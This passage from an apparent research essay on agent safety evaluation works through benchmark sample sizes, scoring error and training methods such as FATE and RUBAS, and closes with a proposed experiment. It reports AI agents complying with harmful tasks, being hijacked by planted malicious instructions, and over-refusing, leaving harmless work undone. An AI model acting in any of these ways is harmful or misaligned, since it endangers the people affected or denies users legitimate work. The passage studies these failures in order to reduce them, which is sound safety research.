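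- *SEAM* (2026) includes harmless twins of risky tasks. Its open-weight and flagship models completed 91.8–99.6% of the twins, so inability can't explain why they often did harm. Another group of proprietary models rarely did harm but left much of the harmless work undone.

The safe success rate has a drawback as a training target because it counts stopping as failure, even in scenarios where the agent cannot finish the task safely. Those scenarios need a separate score that rewards stopping, warning the user or proposing an alternative.

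### How many scenarios are enough?

Return to the eight categories of 25 scenarios, now as a test set. If the true rate of unsafe actions in a category is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent scenarios, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 25 scenarios and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 9.2 points. An agent that acts unsafely in 8 of the 25 scenarios has a measured rate of 32%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 52%. Picking the worst category after seeing the results also adds the upward bias described earlier. If all eight categories had a true rate of 30%, the highest measured rate would average about 43%.

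Now suppose new training lowers the rate in one category, chosen in advance, from 30% to 20%. With 25 scenarios for each model, the difference has a standard error of 12 points, larger than the improvement itself. The test would detect it only about one time in eight. To detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.3\times0.7+0.2\times0.8)}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

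scenarios in that category, or roughly 2,300 across all eight.

Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of scenarios needed to detect a difference between them. If training changes 15% of scenarios from unsafe to safe and 5% from safe to unsafe, about 155 scenarios are enough. Rewording a task adds less information than using a new one, and repeated runs don't add new scenarios. AgentS4D's 20 configurations produced thousands of runs, but from an average of only about 36 cases per kind of harm.

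Scoring errors increase the number of scenarios needed. The automatic scorer in Agent-SafetyBench was 91.5% accurate on a sample of 200 records. If it mislabels safe and unsafe records at the same rate, a true fall from 30% to 20% is measured as a fall from 33.4% to 25.1%, and the unpaired test needs about 470 scenarios instead of 290.

### What agent safety training has compared

The method closest to worst-category training comes from Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*. Their method, FATE, runs an agent on training tasks and collects its failures. The same model proposes eight corrected trajectories for each failure. Automatic checks then score each one from 0 to 1 on four objectives: security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusals, and valid use of tools. FATE discards corrections that miss minimum scores on the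 last three, along with any that another correction matches or beats on every objective. It ranks the rest by

$$r = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m z_m - \lambda\max_m w_m(1-z_m),$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for the largest weighted shortfall.

For legitimate tasks in which someone has planted a malicious instruction, the objectives have weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20. One correction might score 0.8 on every objective, and another 0.6 on usefulness and 1 on the rest. The uneven correction scores higher overall with $\lambda=1$, 0.76 to 0.73, but the even one scores higher with $\lambda=2$, 0.66 to 0.64. The formula takes the maximum over objectives within a single trajectory, so it gives no extra weight to harm categories such as fraud or cybercrime.

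Yin and colleagues do report harmful compliance by category on held-out AgentHarm tasks. The averages match those of their Qwen3-8B model:

| Harm category | Before training | After FATE | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 78.1% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Fraud | 75.0% | 14.1% | 81% |
| Physical harm | 73.4% | 12.5% | 83% |
| Harassment | 68.8% | 10.9% | 84% |
| Illicit behavior | 64.2% | 9.4% | 85% |

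Every category improved by about the same proportion, and their order didn't change. A general improvement in safety lowered the worst category's rate without category weights, as it did with Kumar and colleagues' curriculum. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because AgentHarm has only 40 tasks in each of its own categories, including the reworded versions, and the rates after training are almost perfectly evenly spaced, which is unusual for measured data.

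Dropping the selection of non-dominated corrections raised overall harmful compliance from 12.5% to 20.3%. This ablation removes more than just the worst-objective penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unclear.

RUBAS uses Group Relative Policy Optimization with a reward that averages separate scores for tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the average risk score across four benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a simpler rule-based reward lowered it to 24.2%. Ordinary tool use declined from 83.7% to 79.5%.

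Its average risk score on Qwen3-14B was 24.8%, but the average can mislead because the scores on the four benchmarks were 0%, 0%, 21% and 78%. The 78% comes from attacks that place malicious instructions directly in the prompt, where the rule-based reward scored about the same (77.8%). A worst-group objective is meant for this pattern, although the groups here are benchmarks rather than harm categories.

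The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety reinforcement learning on a mix of conversations and tool-using tasks that covers every harm category in the developer's policy. On agent tasks, the judge's input includes the unsafe action and the earlier turns. Training on every category doesn't show whether giving the worst one extra weight would make agents act more safely.

### An experiment that could settle it

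Agent-SafetyBench is large enough for a first test. Its seven tool-using categories have 250 scenarios each, and 150 per category could be set aside for testing. That is close to the 155 required in the paired calculation, but people would need to check the outcomes because scoring errors increase the number of scenarios needed. The training and test scenarios should use different environments so that memorizing a tool or file name doesn't help.

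Because the benchmark's categories are equal in size, training on the average loss would be the same as giving each category an equal share. The training set would have to be uneven to compare the two, for example with 100 scenarios in two categories and 25 in each of the other five. The experiment would then train one model in three ways: on the average reward, on equal shares, and with group DRO weights based on each category's measured rate of unsafe actions. It could update the weights with Panaganti and colleagues' method for mathematics prompts. The starting model must sometimes act safely in every category, since otherwise reinforcement learning would have no safe actions to reward.

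The conditions for a fair test described earlier also apply here, and each version would need about five random seeds. Before training, the researchers would pick the worst category from the starting model's results on the training scenarios. Afterward, they would compare safe action rates in every category and completion rates on harmless tasks that use the same tools. Testing all the models would take 15,750 runs plus the harmless tasks, a few times as many as Zhou and colleagues ran.

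The most important comparison is between group DRO and equal shares in the preselected category. If the model trained with group DRO does better there and completes as many harmless tasks, the adaptive weights have helped. If it does better only in environments it trained on, it has probably memorized them.
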